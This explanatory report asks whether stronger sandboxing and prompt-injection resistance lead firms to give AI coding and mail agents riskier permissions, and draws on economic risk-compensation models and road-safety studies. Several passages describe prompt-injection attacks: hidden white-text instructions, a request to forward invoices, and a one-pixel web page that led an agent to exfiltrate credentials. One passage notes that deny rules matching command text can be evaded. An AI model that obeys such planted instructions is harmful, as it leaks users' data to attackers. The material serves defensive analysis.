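# Do stronger containment and injection resistance lead people to give AI agents riskier permissions?

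## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk once a protection makes an activity safer, or makes it seem safer. The idea is best known from driving. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer vehicles by driving more dangerously. The question here is whether people also take more risk with AI agents as protections improve. AI agents are AI models that take actions through tools, such as running commands, browsing or sending mail.

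Companies that build agents have put much of their safety effort into confining the agent within limits it should not be able to cross and training the model to ignore instructions planted by strangers. Either protection makes a given action safer, but it also gives the people in charge of the agent a reason to let it reach more files and accounts with fewer checks. If they do, the protection reduces risk by less than its test results suggest, and in the worst case total risk rises.

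### Agents, permissions and permission prompts

Definitions of "agent" vary widely. After reviewing products and older literature, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define an agent as software that can make plans to suit its context in environments that are not fully predictable. They also rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses which function to run, decides whether to keep going, and finally writes and runs new code. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex is near the top. It reads a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history), edits files, runs commands, looks at the results and picks the next step.

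A permission covers what an agent may do without asking and which files, accounts and networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex controls these separately. The sandbox, a walled-off environment for running commands, sets the technical boundary, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes the same division for Claude Code. Widening a permission can therefore mean that the agent asks less often or that it can reach more files, accounts or networks.

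A permission prompt is a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. Anthropic gives an example in its documentation. Claude Code is about to run a project's tests, and the screen shows the description "Run the test suite", the command, and the question whether to proceed. The user has four possible answers:

- yes;
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way;
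- yes, and switch to "auto mode", in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place;
- no.

Two of these answers do more than approve one test run. "Don't ask again" stores a rule that holds in later sessions anywhere in that repository, and "auto mode" hands the reviewing to software. A person thinking about a single command can therefore loosen an agent's permissions for months. Similarly, Codex users can approve an action once or approve that whole type of action, according to OpenAI's *running codex safely*.

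### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, in order to redirect it from the user's task. For example, an office manager asks a mail assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one from a caterer includes white text on a white background telling any assistant that reads it to add a pancake recipe. The assistant adds the recipe to the end of its summary. The recipe is harmless, but the assistant has followed an instruction from someone with no authority over it.

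The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes the weakness to how language models take in text. The manager's request and the caterer's message reach the model as one long sequence, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. If the recipe were replaced with a line asking the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address, the attack's success would depend on the model's resistance to injection and on whether the assistant had permission to send mail.

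Willison warns against giving one system access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, because an attacker can combine the three to steal the data. In 2025 he described an attack that PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated against Google's coding tool Antigravity. A web page disguised as an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type, which led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser.

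### Containment and robustness

Containment means limits enforced outside the model on what the agent can reach, such as a sandbox, a virtual machine or network rules. Robustness is how reliably the model and its classifiers refuse instructions the user did not give, or actions the user did not want. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a boundary in the environment limits what the agent can do, while training, system prompts and classifiers shape only what it tends to do.

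If containment keeps a password out of the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it, whether through a careless user, a model improvising a route to its goal, or an attacker. This guarantee depends on the boundary holding, not on the model's judgement. Robustness lowers the odds that each attack succeeds, so the remaining risk also depends on the number of attempts. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of prompt injections, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted.

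Permission rules count as containment because the surrounding software enforces them, not the model. Some are stronger than others. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) distinguishes guardrails, which check an action once the model has attempted it, from withholding the tool so that the action is never available. Claude Code offers both. A rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's view. A rule that denies only certain commands leaves the tool in place and blocks attempts that match. Because it matches the text of the command, the same program invoked in another form can get past it. Anthropic tells users to add the sandbox when a restriction must hold.

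### Risk as a product of three factors

Safety engineers have long split risk into parts to see which part a measure changes. *Mathematical Evaluations for Controlling Hazards* (Fine, 1971), from the US Naval Ordnance Laboratory, scores a hazard by multiplying ratings for its consequences, its exposure (how often the dangerous situation comes up) and the probability that an accident then follows. The risk of a pedestrian being killed on the laboratory's exit road scored 25 × 3 × 0.5 = 37.5. The risk of an eye injury from compressed-air hoses scored 5 × 10 × 6 = 300 despite its milder consequences, because workers took off their safety glasses many times a day and an injury was then quite possible. Fine warned that a score is meaningless except in comparison with others. The same caution applies to agents, for which reliable absolute figures are scarce.

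Road-safety researchers use the same decomposition. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, writes the expected number of injured people as the amount of traffic, times accidents per unit of traffic, times injuries per accident. He also remarks that researchers seldom investigate how safety measures change the amount of traffic. Risk compensation would show up in that factor.

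For an agent the expression becomes

$$R = E \times p \times h$$

where *E* is exposure, counted as the number of actions the agent takes without a person really checking them; *p* is the chance that one such action goes wrong; and *h* is the average harm when it does. Robustness lowers *p*. Containment mostly lowers *h*, because a failure inside a small space can damage less, and it also brings *p* to zero for actions that the boundary blocks outright. No defence sets *E*. The people who use, employ and configure the agent do that.

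There is a snag. If a firm connects its agent to a customer database, each failure can do more harm than before, so people appear to control *h* as well. The fix is to write one product for each kind of access and add them up:

$$R = \sum_i E_i \times p_i \times h_i$$

Connecting the database then raises one *E* from zero, in a term whose *h* was always large. This form can also represent coverage, meaning which kinds of harm a defence reduces. A sandbox, for example, may shrink the term for shell commands and leave the term for mail unchanged. Anthropic uses a coarser split, into how likely a failure is and its blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Blast radius is a maximum, whereas *h* is an average, and both matter when someone decides what to permit.

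### A firm that widens access step by step

Consider a software firm that adopts a coding agent and extends its permissions in five steps.

1. **One repository, reading only.** The agent can inspect the code and answer questions about it. It cannot edit files or run commands without approval. The likely failure is a wrong answer.
2. **Commands in a sandbox.** The agent edits files in the project folder and runs tests there, with the network switched off. It can wreck the folder, which the firm can usually restore from the repository's history.
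3. **Network access.** The agent downloads packages and reads documentation online. Strangers' text now enters and the firm's private code has a way out, so all three of Willison's conditions hold.
4. **Staff mailboxes.** The agent reads customers' bug reports and drafts or sends replies. Anybody who knows an employee's address can now put text in front of it.
5. **The production database.** The agent works on the live records that customers depend on. Reading them is one thing and changing them another: Anthropic notes that a firm can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to the live system.

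Each step is useful on its own, and taking the first does not commit the firm to the fifth. Suppose the firm is at step 2 when its supplier releases a stronger sandbox, and six months later the agent is reading mail. This sequence alone does not show that the sandbox led the firm to grant that access.

### What can look like risk compensation

Risk compensation occurs when a protection lowers the actual or perceived risk of each action and people increase their exposure as a result. At least three other things could have moved the firm from step 2 to step 4, or made its agent riskier along the way.

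One is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers more and more permission prompts. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of prompts, and the company reports that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more. People then let more actions through unchecked, even though nobody has changed a setting or installed a defence. The 93% figure is weak evidence of inattention by itself, since a careful reader would also approve most requests from an agent that mostly asks to do sensible things.

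Fatigue also makes risk compensation harder to measure. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. This increased exposure a great deal if users had been reading the prompts, but hardly at all if they had been approving them without reading.

Growing capability is another possible explanation, and it is harder to rule out. Wider access is more useful with a better agent, so the firm might have opened the mailboxes even with the old sandbox. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude access it would have refused a year earlier. It cites both improved safeguards and growing capability, since people give up more by not using agents as those agents take on work that once needed a person or a team. Models and defences improved over the same months, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

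Philip Trammell, an economist, distinguishes crowding out from risk compensation in *notes on risk compensation*, a 2024 essay on AI laboratories. When outsiders do more safety work, a laboratory may do less of its own, which is crowding out, or it may build and deploy more powerful systems, which is risk compensation. In the example, crowding out would occur if the firm stopped inspecting outgoing traffic because the supplier now runs a classifier. The firm's agent would do no more than before, but *p* or *h* would rise again.

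Permission prompts are a borderline case between the two, because asking a person is itself one of the firm's safety measures. Dropping prompts raises *E* by letting more actions run unsupervised, so it belongs with risk compensation.

### Two questions

This report's question has two parts. The first is whether people grant wider permissions because the defence improved, and the second is whether total risk rises if they do. Answering the first requires a comparison with what the same people would have permitted over the same period without the improvement. A yes to the first does not settle the second, because wider permissions could add less risk than the better defence removes.

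Defences are often meant to allow wider permissions. OpenAI recommends the Codex sandbox partly because it makes it easier to let the agent work independently, and Anthropic offers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended. Accepting such an offer is not in itself a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues hold that risks to people grow as users cede control, which is plausible if the system and its defences stay the same. But they reached that view by weighing the benefits and risks for each value at different levels of autonomy. They did not compare incidents before and after a defence was introduced, so their argument leaves the second question open.

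The offset is the share of a safety gain that people give up by increasing their exposure, and Trammell points out that it can be partial, full or more than full. As an invented example, suppose the firm's agent runs 1,000 commands a month at step 2, and one of them fails, costing $1,000. The new sandbox cuts the cost of a failure to $100, which saves the firm $900 a month if it keeps running 1,000 commands. If it runs 3,000 instead, its expected losses are $300. It has then given up $200 of the $900, an offset of about 22%, but it gets three times the work done with less risk than before the sandbox. At 10,000 commands, expected losses are back to $1,000 and the offset is 100%. An offset above 100% is called backfire, and it means total risk is higher than before the sandbox.

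Backfire can also occur without ten times the commands. If the firm keeps to 1,000 commands but opens the staff mailboxes because of the new sandbox, which does not protect them, backfire occurs when expected losses from mail exceed $900 a month.

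## Predicting how much of a safety gain will be given back

A firm considering a better sandbox can usually learn from test results how much safer each action will be, but it can't look up how much more its agent will be doing a year later. Economists measure such responses with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one percent. Here, it is the percentage change in exposure when the failure rate changes by one percent.

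### How strongly exposure responds

Start from the product $R = E \times p \times h$, leave the average harm $h$ alone, and suppose that people widen exposure as each action becomes less likely to fail:

$$E \propto p^{-\varepsilon}$$

The elasticity ε is zero if people change nothing, and it grows with the strength of their response. Putting this into the product gives

$$R \propto p^{1-\varepsilon}$$

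so the outcome depends on whether ε is below or above 1. Below 1, total risk falls when $p$ falls, though by less than $p$ does, and the offset is partial. At exactly 1, the extra exposure cancels the improvement. Above 1, total risk rises as each action gets safer, which is backfire.

If a new model fails a tenth as often and its users respond by letting it take twice as many unsupervised actions, ε is about 0.30, because $10^{0.30}$ is about 2. Total risk falls fivefold, instead of the tenfold it would have fallen if users had changed nothing. The table gives other responses to the same tenfold cut in the failure rate.

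| Exposure | ε | Total risk, as a share of its old level | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| doubles | 0.30 | 20% | 11% |
| triples | 0.48 | 30% | 22% |
| grows tenfold | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| grows twentyfold | 1.30 | 200% | 211% |

The users who doubled their exposure had an elasticity of 0.30 but gave back 11% of the gain, or 10 of the 90 percentage points that the new model could have saved them. The two measures agree only at zero and at full offset, so comparing estimates requires knowing which measure each one uses. The formula also applies when a defence lowers $h$ instead of $p$. The software firm that ran three times as many commands after its sandbox cut the loss from a failure tenfold had an ε of 0.48.

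Large safety gains are hard to cancel. If a defence cuts the failure rate a hundredfold, exposure must rise a hundredfold to offset the gain fully. Drivers could not increase their mileage that much, but a firm could run a hundred times as many agent sessions if it found a use for them.

The formula only describes a response, so ε may change from one improvement to the next. The calculation also assumes that the defence covers the added exposure, but a shell sandbox doesn't protect the firm's mailboxes.

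### One firm choosing its permissions

Predicting ε requires a model of what the firm wants, and Philip Trammell's *notes on risk compensation* supplies a simple one. It is about an AI laboratory and existential catastrophe, but Trammell remarks that the same formula fits anyone deploying anything, so long as the bad outcome has a fixed value and the good outcome improves with use. His $C$, how capable or widely deployed a system is, can therefore stand for the permissions a firm grants, and his $S$, the amount of safety work, can stand for the strength of the defence.

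Outsiders set $S$. The firm observes it and then picks $C$. The chance of no disaster is

$$P_{\text{safe}} = e^{-C/S}$$

With no permissions the chance is 1. It falls as the firm grants more, and it falls more slowly behind a strong defence. If no disaster happens, the firm's payoff is $C + k$. A disaster leaves it with zero. The constant $k$ is the value of carrying on without the agent, measured from the disaster upwards, so a firm with a healthy business and no need of agents has a large $k$. The expected payoff is

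$$e^{-C/S}\,(C + k)$$

To find the best $C$, differentiate and set the result to zero:

$$e^{-C/S} - \frac{C+k}{S}\,e^{-C/S} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad C = S - k$$

If $S$ is smaller than $k$, the firm grants nothing. Otherwise, putting $C = S - k$ back into the first formula gives

$$P_{\text{safe}} = e^{k/S - 1}$$

As $S$ grows, $k/S$ shrinks, so every improvement in the defence makes disaster more likely. When $k = 1$, a firm with a defence of strength 1 grants nothing, and its chance of avoiding disaster is 1. That chance falls to 0.61 at strength 2, 0.47 at strength 4, and 0.41 at strength 10.

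The firm has good reason to accept more danger, because its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21, 1.89 and 4.07 over the same four cases.

The firm widens permissions until a little more $C$ raises its payoff by the same proportion as it lowers the chance of getting that payoff. The proportional gain is $1/(C+k)$ and the proportional loss is $1/S$, so when $S$ doubles, $C+k$ must double too. Because $k$ is fixed, $C$ must more than double, so exposure grows faster than the defence. With $k=1$, for example, raising strength from 2 to 4 raises permissions from 1 to 3.

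When $k$ is zero, the firm is as badly off without the agent as after a disaster. It sets $C = S$, and its chance of no disaster is 0.37 at every strength, which is a full offset. A start-up that will fold unless its agent works may be near this point. Improvements make the firm safer only when $k$ is negative, meaning that going without the agent is worse than a disaster. The elasticity is $S/(S-k)$. For $k = 1$ it is 2 at strength 2 and 1.11 at strength 10, so the backfire shrinks towards a full offset as strength grows but never becomes a partial offset.

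Trammell compares the firm to a shopper choosing between carrots (permissions) and potatoes (safety). A better defence is like better carrot-farming technology, which makes carrots cheaper and may well lead the shopper to buy fewer potatoes. His other argument does not depend on the exact formula. With no permissions there is no risk for a defence to reduce, so its benefit has to appear at higher levels of access. On average, then, a defence lowers the risk added by each increase in access, just as better farming technology lowers the price of carrots.

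The exact numbers above depend on the exponential risk curve, but the tendency to grant more access when defences improve is more general. One reader objected that some uses of AI carry no danger, which the exponential curve rules out. Trammell replied with a curve that starts out flat, $1 - C^2/S$. With $k = 0$, the firm's chance of no disaster on this curve is two-thirds at every strength, which is again a full offset. Another of his alternatives, $S/(C+S)$, does not behave as he claims. On that curve the payoff keeps rising with $C$ whenever $S$ exceeds $k$, so the firm has no best stopping point and switches from granting nothing to granting everything once $S$ passes $k$.

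### When more access stops being useful

The model so far assumes that extra permissions are always worth having. If the firm instead has no use for more permissions once $C = 3$, it follows the old rule until the defence reaches strength 4 and then stops adding them.

| Strength of defence $S$ | $C$, no limit | Chance of no disaster | $C$, limit of 3 | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
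| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

Below strength 4, the firm responds to each improvement in the defence by giving the agent more access. Above strength 4, no further access is worth granting, so each improvement goes entirely into safety. The chance of no disaster therefore falls and then rises as the defence gets stronger. The firm needs a defence of strength 6 to be as safe as it was at strength 2, and no finite strength makes it as safe as it was when the agent had no permissions.

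Trammell uses aviation as a real-world example. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash, and passengers had little to gain from flying recklessly. The example is helpful, but it measures total crashes in the first stage and crashes per flight in the second. A falling rate per flight means that $p$ went down, but total risk also depends on the number of flights.

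The sharp turn at strength 4 comes from the hard limit, and Trammell finds it implausible. Even now, making planes 1% safer would surely make pilots a little more careless or airlines a little busier. In practice, the value of more access tapers off, so the response weakens gradually and some of it persists.

A firm will give back more of a safety gain the further it is from the point where more access stops being useful. Trammell gives the example of heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol partly because so few people dare to use it. If heroin were exactly as safe as alcohol, he expects that it would eventually become more popular and kill more people. Drinkers already drink nearly as much as they would if alcohol were harmless, whereas the danger keeps would-be heroin users far from that point. He expects compensation to be stronger in NASCAR racing than in ordinary driving for the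 same reason.

He still thinks backfire is uncommon in practice. He says measured safety improvements usually have some effect in the intended direction, partly because many activities are already near their limit and partly because people take time to respond. The defence works at full strength until they respond, so an early study of a new defence can find no compensation even if a good deal of it comes later.

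### Overrating and underrating a defence

Risk compensation can happen without the false confidence people often blame for it, since the firm above was never mistaken about its defence. Trammell shows that mistakes can enlarge the effect, shrink it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the firm gets wrong. The table gives the chance of no disaster for four firms with $k = 1$ and no limit on useful access.

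| What the firm believes | $S = 1$ | $S = 2$ | $S = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| The defence is always twice as strong as it is | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| The strength is $S^2$, which overrates improvements | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| The strength is $\sqrt{S}$, which underrates them | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The firm that always believes its defence is twice as strong as it is faces far more danger than the accurate firm, but when the defence goes from 2 to 4, both lose about 22% of their remaining safety. A constant error makes a firm reckless from the outset but doesn't change how it reacts to an improvement. The firm that overrates each improvement reacts much too strongly, while the one that underrates them reacts more cautiously, and its safety begins to recover beyond strength 4 even though it has no limit on useful access.

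Risk compensation depends less on a firm's general overconfidence than on whether it overestimates how much the new defence improves on the old one. Prompt-injection benchmarks could lead to such an overestimate. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about fifty times as often after 100 adaptive attempts as after one. A firm that plans around the single-attempt figure while facing persistent attackers is overconfident. If the previous model had the same gap, the firm was equally overconfident before, and the upgrade adds no new distortion. But if the new model improved far more against single attempts than against persistent attackers, the firm will overrate the upgrade and widen permissions too far.

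An improvement that nobody notices has no such effect. If the defence goes from 2 to 4 without the firm's knowledge, the firm keeps $C$ at 1 and its chance of no disaster rises from 0.61 to 0.78. Trammell raises the idea of improving safety secretly but doubts it, since a laboratory has to know about a technique to use it. Suppliers of agents can do this more easily because they can patch a sandbox or retrain a classifier without their customers doing anything, although a customer who sees fewer incidents may eventually work out that something changed.

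### How well the assumptions fit agents

Trammell's disaster wipes out everything, including whatever the firm had gained from its agent. Most agent failures cost a bounded sum and leave the firm in business: a deleted folder, a stolen credential, a week spent restoring records. With bounded losses, the choice resembles an ordinary purchase. Each additional unsupervised action has some value and costs $p \times h$ in expected harm, and the firm adds actions until the next one is worth only that much. If the value of the next action declines as $E^{-1/\varepsilon}$, the firm stops where

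$$E^{-1/\varepsilon} = p \times h \quad\Rightarrow\quad E = (p \times h)^{-\varepsilon}$$

This is the elasticity formula again, with $\varepsilon$ measuring how slowly the value of extra access falls as exposure grows. At $\varepsilon = 1$, doubling exposure halves the value of the next action. Backfire occurs only if the next action keeps more than half its value when exposure doubles.

Someone deciding what to permit can ask how quickly the value of extra use falls for a particular task. A safety gain is unlikely to backfire when the agent runs a test suite, because running it twice as often on the same code finds few extra bugs. Backfire is more likely when the agent answers customers' mail, since the second thousand replies may be worth nearly as much as the first thousand. These are guesses, and a firm would know its own work better.

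When an agent leaks a customer database, the customers bear much of the harm, so the firm has less reason to limit exposure. If the firm bears only a quarter of the harm, it stops where the value of the next action equals a quarter of $p \times h$. With an ε of 0.5, it then chooses twice the exposure it would choose if it bore all the harm, just as it would if it thought its defence was four times as strong as it is. As with the constant error above, ε does not change, but the split does affect whether a backfire is worth accepting. The single firm in Trammell's model ends up with a higher payoff, so a defence that raises the chance of disaster can still be a good bargain. If customers bear three-quarters of the losses and get little of the benefit, that defence can be a bad bargain for everyone taken together.

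Risk compensation has to be distinguished from moral hazard. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) attributes risk compensation to an action becoming less likely to cause harm, and moral hazard to the harm being shifted onto another party. A stronger sandbox can produce risk compensation, while an insurance policy that pays for breaches can produce moral hazard. If a supplier sold both together, the two effects would be hard to separate.

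The other uncertain assumption is the limit on useful access. A better defence can make people stop holding back only if safety concerns were holding them back a lot, a condition that a commenter on Trammell's essay called "meaningful restraint". The commenter doubted that AI developers were showing such restraint. Trammell agreed that there wasn't much at the time and guessed that this would change as systems became able to do more good and more harm.

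How much of a safety gain is given back probably differs from one user of AI agents to the next. A developer who already lets the agent run every command without asking has few permissions left to grant, so a sandbox simply makes that developer safer. A bank that limits its agent to a read-only folder could respond to the same sandbox by granting many more permissions. On this reasoning, a new defence helps careless users most and leads careful users to loosen permissions most. That is a concern because careful users are also the most likely to seek out new defences.

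There is more than one limit on how much access is useful. The software firm that expands its agent's access from a single repository to its production database may run out of useful commands inside the sandbox, then find that access to mail adds new value. Its total risk could fall and then rise at each step, repeating the pattern at the next. More capable agents raise all these limits.

### What competition adds

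A firm with a rival may keep widening its agents' permissions after more access stops being useful in itself, because the extra access can still win customers from the rival. A firm without a rival stops at that point.

An invented case makes this exact. Two identical firms divide a market of fixed size in proportion to the permissions they give their agents. This is the rule that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use for their own contest, with performance in the place of permissions. Each firm avoids disaster with probability $e^{-C/S}$ and loses its share if its own agent causes one. The expected payoff of the firm that chooses $C_1$ is

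$$e^{-C_1/S} \times \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

When each firm does the best it can given the other's choice, both set $C = S/2$, and each has a chance of no disaster of $e^{-1/2}$, or 61%, however strong the defence is. If the defence becomes five times stronger, both firms grant five times the permissions. Each still has half the market and a 39% chance of disaster, so neither gains from the improvement. If both had kept $C$ at 1 behind a defence of strength 10, they would still have split the market equally, but each would have had a 90% chance of no disaster. With a third firm, each sets $C$ at two-thirds of $S$, and the chance of no disaster falls to 51%.

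Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes the same outcome on a larger scale. The app runs the safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model of AI competition by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. The announcement describes a hypothetical breakthrough that makes it cheap to align many AI systems with human values. Every company learns of it, but several years later the deployed systems are as risky as ever. Each company could have built the same system more safely, but it built a more powerful one because its rivals were about to do so.

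Safety gains do last for companies already at what the modellers call the performance boundary, where getting more performance is prohibitively expensive. These companies can't trade a safety improvement for more performance, so it only reduces risk. This is the same as Trammell's limit, and it again implies that safety work helps most where companies care least about safety. Somewhat careful companies operate below the boundary, and for them a safety improvement may not increase total safety unless it is large enough to bring them to the boundary.

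Trammell expects backfire to be typical when a firm has something to lose and is far from its limit. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice, because backfire requires both a safety improvement that carries over to every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. The first requirement explains much of the disagreement, because Trammell's formula assumes that a higher $S$ makes every level of $C$ safer.

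Agent defences often make one kind of action safer without making others safer. A shell sandbox, for example, makes commands safer but does not protect email. A firm that understands this has a reason to run more commands in the sandbox but no new reason to give the agent access to mailboxes. Trammell recommends this kind of safety work, which protects the modest system people were going to deploy anyway without making the ambitious one look acceptable. But a firm that takes the sandbox as a sign that the whole product is safe may grant riskier permissions elsewhere, giving back more of the safety gain.

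Jensen and colleagues study the effect of cheaper computing power rather than better defences. In their model, companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. One company wins, and a disaster at any company harms them all. Greater performance can make safety harder to achieve, and θ measures how much: a 1% rise in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by θ%. When performance and safety both grow with the square root of computing, cheaper computing makes identical competitors safer if θ is below 1 and less safe if θ is above 1. For example, a company that doubles its computing for both purposes gets 19% better odds if θ is 0.5, and 16% worse odds if θ is 1.5.

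In a footnote, Jensen and colleagues separate performance that a company buys from performance that it gets through how it deploys a system. Their example is a self-driving mode that a maker enables only on highways or also on city streets. That choice closely resembles setting an agent's permissions. They expect it to make any given level of safety more expensive, which means θ is above zero, but they do not estimate θ. Estimating it for agents would require measuring, say, how much harder it is to protect an agent with mail access than one without.

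One of their results suggests that competition is the cause. If a principal, such as a government, subsidises a single company heavily enough, the chance of a safe outcome approaches certainty, because rivals can no longer keep up and so the favoured company can be careful. But a modest subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely.

Hostility between rivals can affect whether a safety improvement lowers risk. Stafford and colleagues model two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology first. Each can wait until it understands the technology better. Making the riskiest versions safer can raise total risk at first, because it tempts the states to deploy versions they had been avoiding. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always lower total risk. That level is lower for bitter enemies, because they were willing to deploy the risky versions anyway. But enmity never lowers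 the risk of disaster in the model, and it has the largest effect on a capable state that has fallen behind and can win only by cutting corners.

Some behavioural evidence supports that last point. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who were behind in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Participants' taste for risk alone did not explain the pattern. The setting was artificial and involved no agents or permissions, so the experiment supports the claim that people who are losing take more risk, but it is weak evidence of how much more access a trailing firm would grant.

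Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the risk caused by the race itself from the risk that arises because each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates. In his model, three laboratories choose how much computing to use for research during a period of rapid progress. They get through this period in 18 months, whereas a common rule that served their joint interest would stretch it to 69 months. If full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest before addressing the second cause closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe is 25%.

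Those shares depend heavily on how Gan set up the calculation. He assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing into research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so, so that strength includes the effect of anything his other factors leave out. He calls the numbers illustrative. He also models speed, which a company controls centrally, while thousands of separate teams and users decide on permissions. His qualitative result is more useful to a firm. When one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than if all had followed the same rule. Similarly, a software firm that keeps its agent out of customers' mail while competitors do not should expect a much smaller safety gain across the market than if all did the same, though it still protects its own customers.

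No one should rely heavily on any of these models. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of a related model, warns against updating too strongly on any specific model, "including our own". The distance to the limit is important in all of these models, but none of them measures it.

Firms can also respond to the defences of suppliers or customers, as well as those of competitors. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for hospitals or law firms. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist alone. If that minimum is weak, meaning no higher than the pair would have reached unregulated, the maker can invest less in safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference. The finished product ends up less safe than it would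 be with no rule. This is crowding out, since nobody is using the system more dangerously. It could happen with agents if a rule required employers to install sandboxes and the companies training the models then did less about prompt injection. When the regulator sets suitable standards for both companies, each can rely on the other to do its part, and both can be better off.

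## What drivers did when cars became safer

The models above show how strongly people might respond to a better defence, but their actual response has to be measured. Economists have tried to measure how drivers respond to safer cars since the 1970s. Like a firm with a sandboxed agent, a driver gets protection designed by someone else but chooses how to use it. A seat belt lowers $h$, the harm done in a crash. A driver who responds by going faster, following more closely or paying less attention raises $p$, the chance of a crash per mile.

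### Peltzman's 1975 estimate

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several safety features compulsory in cars, including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, tougher windshields, dual brakes and padded dashboards, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Sam Peltzman told Chicago Booth Review (2016) that he had a research assistant estimate statistically what the death rate would have been without them and compare it with the actual rate. The assistant found no benefit. The result Peltzman put forward most confidently, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

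Peltzman was more cautious about drivers' behavior. In a longer version of the work, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he called the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

Accounts of Peltzman's findings differ on who bore the harm. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists offset the lives saved inside cars. In the 2016 interview, Peltzman recalled that the rules had caused more but milder accidents, leaving the number of driver deaths unchanged. In that version, drivers gave up their own safety gain, perhaps to get home sooner.

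The weak point in Peltzman's analysis is his estimate of how many people would have died without the rules, which he based on past trends in deaths and on economic and other variables. If that estimate was too low, it would have hidden a real benefit. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) instead compared individual vehicles, using records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and allowing for each vehicle's type and age. Occupants of cars built to the federal standards died substantially less often per mile. Those cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas compensation predicts more.

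Peltzman now calls his paper "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He stands by the theory, and says his critics accept it too and argue only about the size of the response in particular cases. This somewhat understates the disagreement, since Robertson's figures for pedestrians contradict his claim about the direction of the response as well as its size.

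### Seat-belt laws

A driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so if pedestrian deaths rise when more drivers buckle up, the likely reason is that people are driving less carefully. Deaths inside cars can't be used for this test because they reflect both the belt's protection and any change in driving.

In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav applied the test to all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. New York passed the first state seat-belt law in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed during that period. Observers at road junctions recorded how many people were wearing belts.

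Even after allowing for income, traffic and other differences, states with more belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars. Cohen and Einav attribute this to people buckling up where driving is dangerous. When they compared each state with itself over time, belt use went with fewer deaths inside cars. They then isolated the part of belt use that the laws had caused, arguing that legislative agendas, not death rates, decided when each state passed its law. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 for laws that allowed a fine only after a stop for something else.

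On that basis, each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year, and the effect on people outside cars was not statistically significant. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of compensation.

Their figures still allow for some offset. In one version of the estimate, a given rise in belt use lowered the death rate inside cars by 0.0052 and raised the rate outside them by 0.0007, in the same units. At face value, the increase outside cars offset about 13% of the decrease inside them. The margin of error on the 0.0007 runs from a small benefit for people outside cars to a harm that would offset about 40% of the occupants' gain, so a full offset looks unlikely.

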